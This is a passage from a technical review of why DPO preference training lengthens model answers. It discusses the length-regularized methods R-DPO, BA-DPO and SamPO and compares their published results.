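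$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[h_\theta(x,y)\,\big|\,|y|=n\big]=\log\frac{p_\theta(n\mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(n\mid x)}+\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,n)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,n)\big)$$

The logarithm is a length term. It is positive if the trained model writes n-token answers more often than the reference model does. The KL divergence is a content term that measures how differently the two models write answers of the same length. It is a sum of n non-negative per-token divergences, so it normally grows with n.

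If training changes the wording of answers but not their lengths, the length term is zero. With a content term of 0.02 per token, the average log-ratio is still 1 for a 50-token answer and 6 for a 300-token one. At β = 0.1, their implicit rewards are 0.1 and 0.6, even though training has not made the model more likely to write long answers.

The size of the effect is also plausible. When training changes the token probabilities only slightly, the variance of the log-ratio at each token is about twice its mean. If the content term is k per token and answer lengths have mean m and variance V, length alone then explains a share of about

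$$R^2\approx\frac{kV}{kV+2m}$$

*BA-DPO* measured per-token KL divergences of 0.018 and 0.033 for two DPO-trained models. If answers average 160 tokens with a standard deviation of 100, the R² would be 0.36 and 0.51, respectively. These are rough estimates of scale, because the KL figures come from other models and data and the lengths are illustrative. They still show that an R² of 0.30–0.46 can appear in a model that has not learned to write longer answers.

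The derivation does not apply to the preference data because the trained model did not write it, so the weak correlation there is unsurprising. *Reward Bias Substitution* makes the general point that how strongly a reward depends on a feature is determined by the responses used to measure that dependence as well as by the reward.

Some of Park and colleagues' own results favour this explanation. They repeated the regression on models trained with R-DPO, their version of DPO with a length penalty, and found a substantial correlation for every model on its own answers. These answers stayed much closer in length to the supervised model's, so the correlation can persist without most of the growth in length. They also found only a weak relation between average length and KL divergence from the reference model. Penalized models with a small β wrote answers as short as those of ordinary DPO at β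 = 0.5 but had moved further from the reference, so training can evidently change the content of answers a great deal without lengthening them.

The evidence for length exploitation in these experiments is that answers grow longer while win rates stop improving. The length term measures the same growth, because it compares how often the two models write answers of each length. The R² reflects both the length term and the content term, so it cannot measure how much of the reward comes from a learned preference for length. If a model had learned to write shorter answers, its length term would fall as n increased, which could cancel or reverse the correlation.

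### Training only on longer or only on shorter chosen responses

Lu and colleagues trained Tulu 2 13B on each of their two sets of 27,000 UltraFeedback pairs. In one set the chosen response was always longer than the rejected one, and in the other it was always shorter. They also trained the model on the full dataset of about 61,000 pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent on tests of school mathematics (GSM8K), following precise instructions (IFEval), physical common sense (PIQA), general knowledge (MMLU) and resistance to common falsehoods (TruthfulQA).

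| Training pairs | GSM8K | IFEval | PIQA | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 40.56 | 37.17 | 81.39 | 55.53 | 33.78 | 49.69 |
| Chosen response longer | 41.24 | 37.89 | 81.28 | 55.86 | 38.68 | 50.99 |
| Chosen response shorter | 34.50 | 6.00 | 77.09 | 54.87 | 30.48 | 40.59 |
| All pairs | 42.61 | 43.76 | 81.77 | 55.85 | 35.86 | 51.97 |

Training on shorter chosen responses lowered the MMLU score by less than a point, but the IFEval score fell sharply. The score on GSM8K, which also requires a written solution, fell by six points. The model seems to have kept its knowledge but lost much of its ability to write complete answers that follow instructions.

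Training on the full dataset gave the best average score, mostly because of IFEval. Pairs with a shorter chosen response may therefore help when mixed with the others, although the full dataset also has more than twice as many pairs as either subset. On a common set of test pairs, the implicit reward changed similarly during training on the longer-chosen and full datasets, but collapsed with the shorter-chosen one. This test favors longer responses because chosen responses in UltraFeedback tend to be longer.

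The subset sizes imply that the chosen response is the shorter one in at least 44% of pairs (27,000 of 61,000), so the labels do not consistently favor length. DPO on the full dataset still raised the model's average answer length on AlpacaEval 2 from 262 to 372 tokens. In a longer run, answers continued to lengthen over three epochs.

The subset experiment measured accuracy, not length, so it cannot show how much of this growth comes from the labels and how much from the method. *BA-DPO* comes closer, using the MultiPref dataset, whose human annotators have a 0.99 log-odds preference for a response at least 1.5 times as long as the other. The researchers added a parameter to the loss that can account for this shared preference, so the model does not have to learn it. This removed 45–51% of the lengthening at a model size of 0.5 billion parameters and 46–50% at 8 billion.

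About half of the growth on MultiPref therefore seems to come from the annotators' preference for clearly longer responses. This probably underestimates the labels' total contribution, because the parameter ignores smaller differences in length and settled at 0.69–0.81, below the 0.99 estimated from the votes. The votes also do not distinguish a preference for length itself from a preference for the better content that came with it. The same annotators favoured Markdown formatting about as strongly as length, yet DPO clearly amplified only length, so the strength of a preference in the labels does not determine how much DPO amplifies it.

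### Length in studies of overoptimization

Overoptimization occurs when a model keeps improving by the measure used in training while its real quality stalls or declines. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied overoptimization in DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same reward margin. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR, using seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

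Win rates first rose and then fell as models moved further from the reference model. Models with a loose KL constraint often performed best after only a quarter of an epoch. Length did not explain all of this decline, because a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with Park and colleagues' length penalty also overoptimized. At low KL divergence, that model had a lower win rate than standard DPO.

They also regressed the log-ratio on length, using summaries that each model wrote for held-out prompts. Length explained much more of the variance for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones. At every size, it explained more when the model had stayed close to the reference model. They suggest that a model relies more on simple features such as length when it has limited capacity or limited freedom to move away from the reference.

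The content term could also explain the effect of size. The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL divergences under the same settings, which would raise its R² even without a stronger preference for length. But the content term cannot explain the effect of the KL constraint, because it would lower R² when a model stays closer to the reference model.

A change in the length term could explain the high R² of models that have moved little. If training altered only the probability of stopping, by the same amount at every position, the log-ratio would be an exact linear function of length and R² would be 1, however small the change. The high R² of these models therefore suggests that length makes up a large share of what they have learned. This fits the early growth that Park and colleagues observed and is better evidence of a learned length preference than the size of their R² values.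 The comparison is approximate because the published regression equation has no intercept and its R² may not be equivalent to theirs.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, the loss has infinitely many solutions that give probability to responses outside the data. Their simplest example has three possible responses and two votes in the data, one for the first response over the second and one for the second over the first. The loss is at its minimum when the model gives each of these two a probability of one half, and also in the limit where the third response has all the probability. They then trained a small recurrent network on a toy task with a single preference pair, and all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside that pair.

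This explains how a model can learn to write answers unlike any in its data, but not why those answers are long. The length must come from how the network generalizes from its training pairs, and one plausible influence is that those pairs slightly favor longer answers.

### Starting checkpoints and model size

The growth in length varies widely between starting models, and in some experiments DPO shortened answers. The table gives average lengths in tokens. "SFT" marks models that had received only supervised fine-tuning. Most "chat" and "instruct" models had also received preference training from their developers.

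| Study | Starting model | Test prompts | Before DPO | After DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 2 13B SFT | AlpacaEval 2 | 220 | 266 | +21% |
| | Llama 2 13B Chat | AlpacaEval 2 | 452 | 487 | +8% |
| | Llama 3 8B SFT | AlpacaEval 2 | 167 | 235 | +41% |
| | Llama 3 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 326 | 393 | +21% |
| | Qwen2 7B SFT | AlpacaEval 2 | 173 | 204 | +18% |
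| | Qwen2 7B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 373 | 437 | +17% |
| Lu and colleagues | Tulu 2 13B SFT | AlpacaEval 2 | 262 | 372 | +42% |
| | Llama 3 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 421 | 422 | 0% |
| *BA-DPO* | Qwen2.5 0.5B, after SFT | MultiPref | 289 | 385 | +33% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B, after SFT | MultiPref | 310 | 378 | +22% |
| *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* | an SFT model | Arena-Hard | 1,254 | 921 | −27% |
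| | an instruct model | Arena-Hard | 580 | 533 | −8% |

Lu and colleagues attribute the stable length of Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers to the model's extensive earlier training, which already included DPO. But when Liu and colleagues ran DPO on the same model, also with UltraFeedback, its answers grew by 21%. The two groups measured different lengths even before DPO (421 and 326 tokens), so they must have sampled or counted answers differently, and their training settings may have differed too. The starting checkpoint alone therefore does not determine whether DPO lengthens answers.

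Liu and colleagues conclude that DPO consistently makes models more verbose, with one exception in their own results. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, Qwen2 7B Instruct's answers shortened from 359 tokens to 321 after DPO. Answers from their SFT models grew by a larger percentage than answers from the corresponding instruct models, partly because they were shorter to begin with. DPO added 68 tokens to the Llama 3 SFT model's answers and 67 to the instruct model's. For Qwen2, it added 31 tokens to the SFT model's answers and 64 to the instruct model's.

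Both decreases in answer length in the 2026 study of token weighting came with large gains in quality. The SFT model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 9.9% to 38.5% as its answers shortened. It had been writing 1,254 tokens per answer and rarely winning, so it may well have been rambling, and DPO could have taught it to stop sooner. Answers on Arena-Hard do not always get shorter, though. Those from Liu and colleagues' Llama 3 8B Instruct grew from 470 tokens to 560.

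The evidence that larger or more capable models resist length bias is limited. In *BA-DPO*, answer length grew less for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the 0.5-billion-parameter one. However, the models came from different families, and the researchers updated all the weights of the smaller model but trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA) for the larger one.

Liu and colleagues measured sensitivity to length indirectly, by finding how much LD-DPO had to discount the tokens beyond the shorter response's length to get the best results. The best weight for these tokens, ρ, was 0.3 for Llama 2 13B Chat, 0.5 for Llama 3 8B Instruct and 0.6 for Qwen2 7B Instruct, where 1 is ordinary DPO. They define sensitivity as 1 − ρ and conclude that weaker models are more sensitive. But Llama 2 13B Chat, the most sensitive by this measure, lengthened its answers the least under DPO. The measure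 may reflect which discount most improves benchmark scores more than how much a model lengthens its answers.

### Repeated rounds of DPO

In iterative DPO, the latest model writes new answers, a reward model or another judge labels them, DPO trains on the resulting pairs, and the cycle repeats. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, applied iterative DPO to OpenChat 3.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, with a 34-billion-parameter reward model as judge. The starting model's answers averaged 1,376 characters on AlpacaEval 2. Without a length penalty, the average rose to 2,058 after one round and about 5,600 after three, almost three times the GPT-4 baseline's average. The answers contained meaningless repetition and needlessly complex reasoning.

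The paper's results table gives the model a raw win rate of 57.6% and a length-controlled rate of 45.5% after three rounds. The text gives the length-controlled rate as 12%, probably a mistake for the 12-point difference between the two. After one round of DPO, the rates were 30.4% and 29.6%, so the later rounds did more than add length. But the score on Arena-Hard fell from 22.1% to 18.1%.

*AIPO* (2024) similarly found that dividing a fixed amount of training data into more rounds raised the model's best performance. It also made length exploitation worse, enough that it could prevent further improvement.

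The DPO objective suggests why. In many iterative methods, including that of Liu, Zhou and colleagues, each round uses the latest model as the new reference. If the reward stays the same and every round reaches its ideal solution, the model after T rounds is

$$\pi_T(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{T\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Three rounds at β = 0.1 are then equivalent to one round at β = 0.033, so the penalty for moving away from the original model weakens with every round. The gap between chosen and rejected lengths can also widen, because in the calculation for HH and TL;DR it is proportional to the variance of answer lengths, which is likely to increase as answers get longer.

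Lu and colleagues used the term "iterative DPO" for a procedure that updates the reference model but keeps the same preference data. Compared with ordinary DPO, average answer length rose from 372 to 400 tokens for Tulu 2 13B and from 54 to 67 for Pythia 2.8B on TL;DR, but fell from 422 to 403 for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Updating the reference model is therefore not always enough to lengthen answers, and the new answers and labels in other iterative methods probably also contribute to length.

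Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) describe how that feedback works in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*. The model produces answers with features that judges tend to prefer, the judge rewards those features, and the next round strengthens them. They trained a Mistral 7B model on 10,000 labelled pairs from UltraFeedback, then in rounds of 5,000 new prompts. They used GPT-4o to infer which features, such as clarity or conciseness, had decided each preference. The mix of features drifted further from the original with each round, both with labels from an external reward model and with SPA, which takes its labels from DPO's implicit reward.

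SPA samples two answers from the current model and labels the one with the higher implicit reward as chosen. The correlation between length and implicit reward that Park and colleagues measured therefore affects training directly, which it does not do in ordinary DPO. Longer answers would tend to be chosen even if the correlation came entirely from the content term, and the next round would train the model to prefer them.

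## Adding a length penalty to the DPO loss

The most direct way to stop DPO from amplifying a slight preference for length is to add a penalty for every token the model generates. Park and colleagues derived such a penalty for DPO in 2024, and their method, length-regularized DPO (R-DPO), has since become a standard baseline.

### Deriving R-DPO

In RLHF, a developer can subtract a penalty from the reward model's score before reinforcement learning begins. DPO has no separate reward model to adjust. Park and colleagues therefore put the penalty into the RLHF objective and repeated the DPO derivation from there:

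$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)-\alpha|y|\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here r is still the reward behind the labellers' choices, and α is the charge per token. The solution has the same form as before, with r − α|y| in place of r:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-\alpha|y|)/\beta}$$

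Taking logarithms and solving for r moves the penalty to the other side of the equation, where it has a plus sign:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)+\alpha|y|$$

In the Bradley–Terry formula the two copies of β log Z(x) cancel again, and the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{R\text{-}DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\Delta+\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)\Big]$$

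where Δ is the ordinary DPO reward margin. The same steps work for any penalty that depends only on the prompt and the response.

The plus sign makes the length term a penalty on length, though it can look like a bonus for longer chosen responses. A minus sign would reward length. The whole expression inside the sigmoid represents the difference in the labellers' reward. If the chosen response is longer, the length term already accounts for part of that difference, so the model can fit the labeller's choice with a smaller margin Δ. If the chosen response is shorter, the length term is negative and Δ has to be larger.

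The same effect appears in the gradient, where the weight on a pair changes from σ(−Δ) to σ(−Δ − α(|y_w| − |y_l|)). With α = 0.01 and Δ still at zero, a pair whose chosen response is 100 tokens longer gets a weight of σ(−1) = 0.27 instead of 0.5, and a pair whose chosen response is 100 tokens shorter gets σ(1) = 0.73. Park and colleagues describe this as a separate learning rate for each example.

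The length term contains no trainable parameters, so it has no gradient and only changes the weight of each pair. R-DPO never measures the length of the model's own answers. It also never reverses a preference, so if the chosen response were longer in every pair, each update would still favour the longer response, but with a smaller weight. The method therefore relies on datasets with many pairs in which the chosen response is shorter, such as UltraFeedback.

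R-DPO is also equivalent to ordinary DPO with a reference model that produces shorter answers than π_ref does. The probabilities of this reference are π_ref(y|x) multiplied by e^(−α|y|/β) and rescaled to add up to one.

Any change of reference model can introduce a length term like this one, and it is easy to overlook. For example, a uniform distribution over a vocabulary of V tokens gives an n-token response a probability of V⁻ⁿ. Using this distribution as the reference therefore produces a term in the loss equal to β log V times the difference in length, which is R-DPO's term with α = β log V. *AlphaDPO* (2024) makes this replacement but treats the resulting term as a constant.

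### How strong a given α is

The optimal policy with a length penalty multiplies a response's odds by e^(−α/β) for each extra token, compared with the optimal policy without one. The ratio α/β therefore sets the strength of the penalty, and even a small α can be severe when β is small. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.1, one extra token lowers the odds by about 10%, and 100 extra tokens lower them by a factor of about 22,000.

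That factor applies to two responses with equal reward. A longer response can offset the penalty by being better, and α determines how much better it must be. At α = 0.01, a response that is 100 tokens longer needs a reward that is higher by 1, enough to win 73% of comparisons. At α = 0.05, its reward must be higher by 5, enough to win 99.3%.

Published values of α differ by a factor of more than 300. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) used 0.003, tuned on validation data, and *BA-DPO* used 0.005. Meng and colleagues searched values from 0.05 to 1.0, with β between 0.01 and 0.1, and *ξ-DPO* (2026) lists the same range. The table shows what some of these settings imply for two equally good responses of different lengths.

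| Setting | α | β | α/β | Odds factor for 10 more tokens | Odds factor for 100 more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization* | 0.003 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| *BA-DPO*, on MultiPref | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.007 |
| Park and colleagues, on HH | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| Mildest setting in the range of *ξ-DPO* | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.007 | 2 × 10⁻²² |

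At the top of that range, where α is 1.0, a response ten tokens longer would have to win 99.995% of comparisons to make up for the penalty. Pairs with a longer chosen response would have almost no influence on training. Yet the two Mistral models that Meng and colleagues trained with R-DPO scored within 2.5 points of their DPO counterparts on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Either the selected settings were near the low end of the range and training stayed far from the ideal solution, or the code measured length on a different scale.

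The rough calculation that predicted the growth on HH and TL;DR also gives a break-even value for α. If the labellers' reward rises by c per token, the penalized model learns a slope of c − α, so

$$\text{growth in average length}\approx\frac{(c-\alpha)\,s^2}{\beta},\qquad\text{which is zero at}\quad \alpha=c\approx\frac{G}{s^2}$$

G is again the average gap between chosen and rejected lengths, and s² is the variance of answer length. The break-even α is about 0.0007 for HH and 0.014 for TL;DR, a twentyfold difference between datasets with similar gaps. Both figures are probably too low because they use the variance across the whole dataset, when only the smaller variance among answers to the same prompt matters.

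Park and colleagues set the length penalty well above these values, at 0.01 on HH and 0.05 on TL;DR, so by this calculation their models should have written shorter answers than the supervised model. The answers were slightly longer instead, so the penalty was much weaker in practice than the ideal solution implies.

### Park and colleagues' results

The experiments used the same models and sample size as the tests of ordinary DPO. GPT-4 compared each answer with the chosen response in the dataset, with the two shown in random order. With 256 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about five percentage points at 90% confidence, so the tests could detect large differences but not small ones.

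At the same β, the penalty shortened answers considerably. It raised the win rate slightly on HH and lowered it slightly on TL;DR, but neither change was statistically significant.

The gains that the paper emphasizes come from a different comparison. Ordinary DPO also keeps answers fairly short when β is large. Penalized models with a small β wrote answers of about the same average length as ordinary DPO models with β = 0.5, but their win rates were close to 20% higher on HH and close to 15% higher on TL;DR. The length penalty was therefore a better way to limit length than a strong KL constraint, which also restricts useful changes. Because the compared models differ in β as well as in the penalty, these figures do not show how much adding the penalty to a given DPO run would improve its win rate.

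The paper reports its settings inconsistently. It gives the α values for TL;DR as 0.2 and 0.5 in one place and 0.02 and 0.05 in another, and the smaller pair is more plausible. It also names two different versions of GPT-4 as the judge.

GPT-4's bias toward long answers should have worked against R-DPO when the competing model wrote more. The printed prompt for TL;DR, like the first one in the original DPO paper, has no instruction to favor concision. However, GPT-4 was a limited check on accuracy. One R-DPO answer that the paper shows as a win says that renting a U-Haul truck requires 2.5 years of driving experience, a rule that appears to be invented.

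Park and colleagues infer from the weak link between length and KL divergence that length is only one of several features labellers respond to. In practice, β and α control different things, so a developer can loosen one while tightening the other.

Park and colleagues suspect that win rates on HH peak early because DPO learns length before subtler features. If so, a length penalty should remove the peak. They trained a penalized model with β = 0.1 for two passes through the data. Its answers hardly got longer, and its win rate kept rising. At the end, it had a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, with answers little more than half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence.

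This fits their explanation, but it is only one comparison on one dataset. Length also cannot be the only cause of early peaks, because the penalized model of Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues overoptimized too.

Park and colleagues found more direct support for the derivation in the implicit reward, which correlated negatively with length on the preference data when the penalty was strong. The theory predicts this because the implicit reward should approximate r − α|y| rather than r.

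α transfers poorly between setups. In a smaller test, Park and colleagues trained Microsoft's 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 on UltraFeedback with β = 0.1. Ordinary DPO raised the average length of its MT-Bench answers from 252 to 276, while DPO with α = 0.05 raised it to 269. The penalty therefore removed less than a third of the growth, and the quality score barely changed (6.50 against 6.48 out of 10). On MultiPref, by contrast, *BA-DPO* reports that α = 0.02 with the same β made a small model's answers collapse. Kim and colleagues tried 0.1 and 0.01 in their iterative setup, and R-DPO reduced average length only from 1,709 to 1,613.

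### A penalty in repeated rounds

Iterative DPO needs a length correction more than a single round does, because each round starts from the previous round's longer answers. Liu, Zhou and colleagues trained a model for three rounds without a penalty, and its answers reached about 5,600 characters each. They added the R-DPO term and called the resulting method iterative length-regularized DPO (iLR-DPO).

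The first round trained on existing answers from Nectar, a dataset of chat prompts with responses ranked by GPT-4. The researchers left out the penalty in this round because the answers of most top models on AlpacaEval 2 averaged about 2,000 characters, and their own model's were still much shorter. The second and third rounds used pairs of the model's own answers and set α to 0.02. Each round used the latest model as its reference, so the penalty, like the reward, applied afresh each time.

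| Model | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1,376 | 12.4% | 17.7% |
| Round 1, no penalty | 2,058 | 30.5% | 29.4% |
| Round 2, α = 0.02 | 1,938 | 41.7% | 42.1% |
| Round 3, α = 0.02 | 2,045 | 50.3% | 50.5% |
| Round 3 without any penalty | about 5,600 | 57.6% | 45.5% |

The length-controlled win rate rose by 21 points over the two penalized rounds while length stayed almost constant, so most of the improvement did not come from longer answers. Compared with three unpenalized rounds, training with the penalty gave a raw win rate seven points lower and a length-controlled win rate five points higher, with answers less than 40% as long.

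Results on other tests were more mixed. On MT-Bench, the penalized model scored 7.02, compared with 6.41 for the unpenalized one. On Arena-Hard, it won 20.7% of comparisons, compared with 18.1% for the unpenalized model, but a single round of ordinary DPO had reached 22.1%. Accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics test fell from 72.0% for the starting model to 65.8% for the penalized one, with nearly all of the drop in the second round. The cause of the drop is uncertain because the penalty and training on the model's own answers both began in that round, and the paper gives no GSM8K score for the unpenalized model.

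Liu, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a long answer is not necessarily verbose. They suggest training a reward model to detect verbosity and using its score in place of the token count. The derivation still holds with this change because it works for any penalty on a response.

### Learning the length preference from the votes

R-DPO requires the developer to choose α. *BA-DPO* (bias-adjusted DPO), by Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (September 2026), instead estimates the labellers' preference for length during training.

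The method starts from a modified Bradley–Terry model in which annotator k sees a response's reward as r(x, y) + θ_k δ(y). The number δ is 1 if the response has a declared attribute and 0 otherwise, and θ_k is that annotator's bias towards the attribute. The bias is added to the reward and does not involve Z(x), so the DPO derivation goes through unchanged:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BA\text{-}DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(k,x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\Delta+\theta_k(\delta_w-\delta_l)\big)\Big]$$

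Training adjusts the language model and the θ values together, and the developer then discards the θ values. If the attribute were the token count and θ were fixed at α, the loss would be the same as the R-DPO loss.

For length, the researchers set δ to 1 for a response with at least 1.5 times as many words as the other response in its pair. On MultiPref, 59% of votes concern such a pair. The estimated preference for the longer response is 0.99 in log-odds, and it changes little with other thresholds (0.91 at a ratio of 1.25 and 1.05 at a ratio of 3). Marking the longer response in every pair would not work, because only pairs of equal length would then show what annotators prefer when length is not a factor, and there are almost none.

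The parameter θ changes the weights much as a length penalty does. When θ is 0.8 and Δ is zero, a pair has a weight of 0.31 if the much longer response was preferred and 0.69 if it was rejected. But this adjustment does not grow with the length gap, whereas the length term in R-DPO does. With α = 0.005, that term is 0.8 for a gap of 160 tokens and 2.5 for a gap of 500.

θ itself rises whenever longer responses win more often than the current model and θ predict, and it stops when the predictions match the votes. A single θ for all annotators worked about as well as a shared average with an individual deviation for each one. Fitting a completely separate θ for each of the 227 annotators worked poorly. It removed only 17% of the lengthening, against about half for the other two versions, because each parameter learned only from its own annotator's votes and moved too slowly.

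### Why votes alone cannot determine α

*BA-DPO* includes a theorem about what preference votes can reveal. Suppose all annotators favour long responses. One explanation is that long responses are better, so the preference belongs in the reward. Another is that long responses are no better and every annotator has the same bias. To move from the first explanation to the second, subtract a constant c from the reward of every long response and add c to every annotator's θ. The two changes cancel in the loss:

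$$\big(r_w-c\,\delta_w\big)-\big(r_l-c\,\delta_l\big)+(\theta_k+c)(\delta_w-\delta_l)=r_w-r_l+\theta_k(\delta_w-\delta_l)$$

Both explanations give every vote the same probability, so no number of votes can distinguish between them. If shared comparisons link all the annotators, the votes determine how much more one annotator favours length than another (the difference between their θ values), but not the average bias.

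Even votes on a pair of responses that differed only in length would not separate the bias from the true value of length, because they would measure only the sum of the two.

The same argument applies to R-DPO, because adding c|y| to the implicit reward and subtracting c from α leaves the expression inside the sigmoid unchanged. In theory, the best models trained with α = 0 and α = 0.01 therefore fit the preference data equally well. But at β = 0.1, the odds of generating a given response rather than one 100 tokens shorter differ between the two models by a factor of 22,000.

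A developer therefore cannot find the correct α by checking which value best predicts held-out votes. Real training runs stop before the optimum, so accuracy may differ between values of α, but the differences reflect how far training has gone rather than whether length is valuable. Tuning α on win rates doesn't avoid the problem, because the result depends on how much the judge favors long answers.

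Choosing α means deciding how much of the labellers' preference for longer answers to treat as bias. Setting α to zero treats all of it as a preference for quality. Setting α to the rate at which the labellers' reward rises with length treats all of it as bias, including any part that came from better content in longer answers. A larger α trains the model to favour brevity more than the labellers did. On MultiPref, even α = 0.005 seems to have had this effect, since the trained model's implicit reward tended to be higher for the shorter response.

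This decision is still necessary when θ is learned. BA-DPO starts with θ at zero and the trained model identical to the reference, and θ has a much higher learning rate than the model. θ therefore absorbs most of the shared preference before the model does, and the model stays closer to the reference's behaviour. The loss does not require that outcome. In the experiment with planted preferences for certain names, BA-DPO removed 93% of the gender-related shift at one adapter learning rate but 72% at four times that rate, although θ settled at nearly the same value.

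By default, BA-DPO treats the reference model's behaviour as neutral. The researchers also show how to target a chosen rate instead, such as using names associated with women half the time. They argue that length has no comparable fair value and that the reference model is the only sensible baseline for it. But the reference model's typical length results from earlier training and may be too long or too short for a given use.

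Information from outside the votes could resolve this. *BA-DPO* suggests collecting a small set of judgments from annotators known to be unbiased, which would determine the average. A developer can also choose a target length and adjust α until the model meets it. Similarly, Liu, Zhou and colleagues used the 2,000-character average of leading models to decide when to start penalizing.

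## Scoring equal amounts of text in both responses

A length penalty such as R-DPO's changes the weight of each preference pair but still sums over every token. SamPO and LD-DPO, both published in 2024, change the sum so that the longer response's extra tokens count for less or are left out. Lu and colleagues, who proposed SamPO, describe this as correcting DPO's KL divergence, using that term for the log-ratio of a single response rather than an average over responses.

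### SamPO: a random sample of the longer response

For each pair, SamPO works as follows.

1. Compute the log-ratio of every token in both responses, as in DPO.
2. Let m be the number of tokens in the shorter response.
3. Keep all tokens of the shorter response and draw m tokens at random from the longer one, with every position equally likely.
4. Sum the log-ratios of the kept tokens and use the difference between the two sums in the DPO loss.

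If S_w and S_l are the sets of kept positions, the margin is

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{SamPO}}=\beta\sum_{t\in S_w}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,\,y_{w,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,t}\mid x,\,y_{w,<t})}-\beta\sum_{t\in S_l}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x,\,y_{l,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,t}\mid x,\,y_{l,<t})},\qquad |S_w|=|S_l|=m$$

The omitted tokens remain in the context, so the probabilities of the kept tokens are the same as in DPO.

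Suppose the chosen response has 300 tokens, the rejected one has 200, and β is 0.1. Training has raised the log-probability of the first 200 tokens of the chosen response by 5 and that of the last 100 by 1, and has lowered the log-probability of the rejected response by 2. The DPO margin is 0.1 × (6 + 2) = 0.8. SamPO draws 200 of the chosen response's 300 tokens at random. The log-ratios of the 300 tokens average 0.02, so the sampled tokens contribute 4 on average, and the average margin is 0.1 × (4 + 2) = 0.6. If the token log-ratios have a standard deviation of 0.2, the margin varies between draws with a standard deviation of about 0.16.

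Averaged over many draws, the SamPO margin is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta_{\mathrm{SamPO}}\big]=\beta\,m\,\big(\bar h_w-\bar h_l\big)$$

where h̄_w and h̄_l are the average log-ratios per token. SamPO therefore compares two per-token averages and multiplies the difference by the shorter length. This is very close to an alternative that Lu and colleagues considered and rejected, which multiplies the same difference by the mean of the two lengths. In the example, that version gives 0.1 × 250 × 0.03 = 0.75.

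They preferred sampling because averaging removes the variation among tokens. They tested both versions on Tulu 2 13B, along with a "top-K" version that keeps the m tokens with the largest log-ratios. Accuracy is the average over their five benchmarks.

| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 9.99% | 5.09% | 262 | 49.69% |
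| DPO | 15.02% | 10.66% | 372 | 52.80% |
| SamPO, random sample | 17.60% | 11.77% | 339 | 52.99% |
| Scaled average | 14.53% | 9.21% | 283 | 52.40% |
| Top-K | 14.34% | 10.65% | 341 | 52.25% |

Sampling had the best win rates, but averaging controlled length much better. DPO added 110 tokens to the starting model's answers. Averaging cut that increase by 89 tokens, and sampling cut it by 33.

The experiment does not show why sampling did better. The two versions have similar expected margins, so the difference must come from the randomness or the scale. Multiplying by the mean length instead of the shorter length acts like a larger β. But when Lu and colleagues doubled β from 0.05 to 0.1 on Llama 3 8B Instruct, SamPO's length-controlled win rate fell by only 0.9 points, so scale probably explains little of the three-point gap. Randomly omitting tokens may reduce overfitting, but they did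 not test this.

The weak result for top-K is easier to explain. The largest 200 of 300 log-ratios have a higher average than all 300, so top-K again inflates the reward of the longer response.

Lu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with three random seeds to check how much the results depend on chance. The length-controlled win rates were 35.1%, 34.4% and 34.0%, and the average lengths were 377, 372 and 378 tokens. These runs used iterative SamPO, which also updates the reference model during training, so they are only indirect evidence about the stability of the basic method.

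A separate test varied β over one epoch of training. At β = 0.5, the model's answers averaged 424 tokens, almost the same as the starting model's 421. They averaged 420 tokens at β = 0.1, 396 at 0.05 and 317 at 0.01. A smaller β therefore made answers shorter, whereas it made them longer in Park and colleagues' experiments with ordinary DPO. Without a matching DPO series on Llama 3, it is unclear how much of this reversal is due to sampling.

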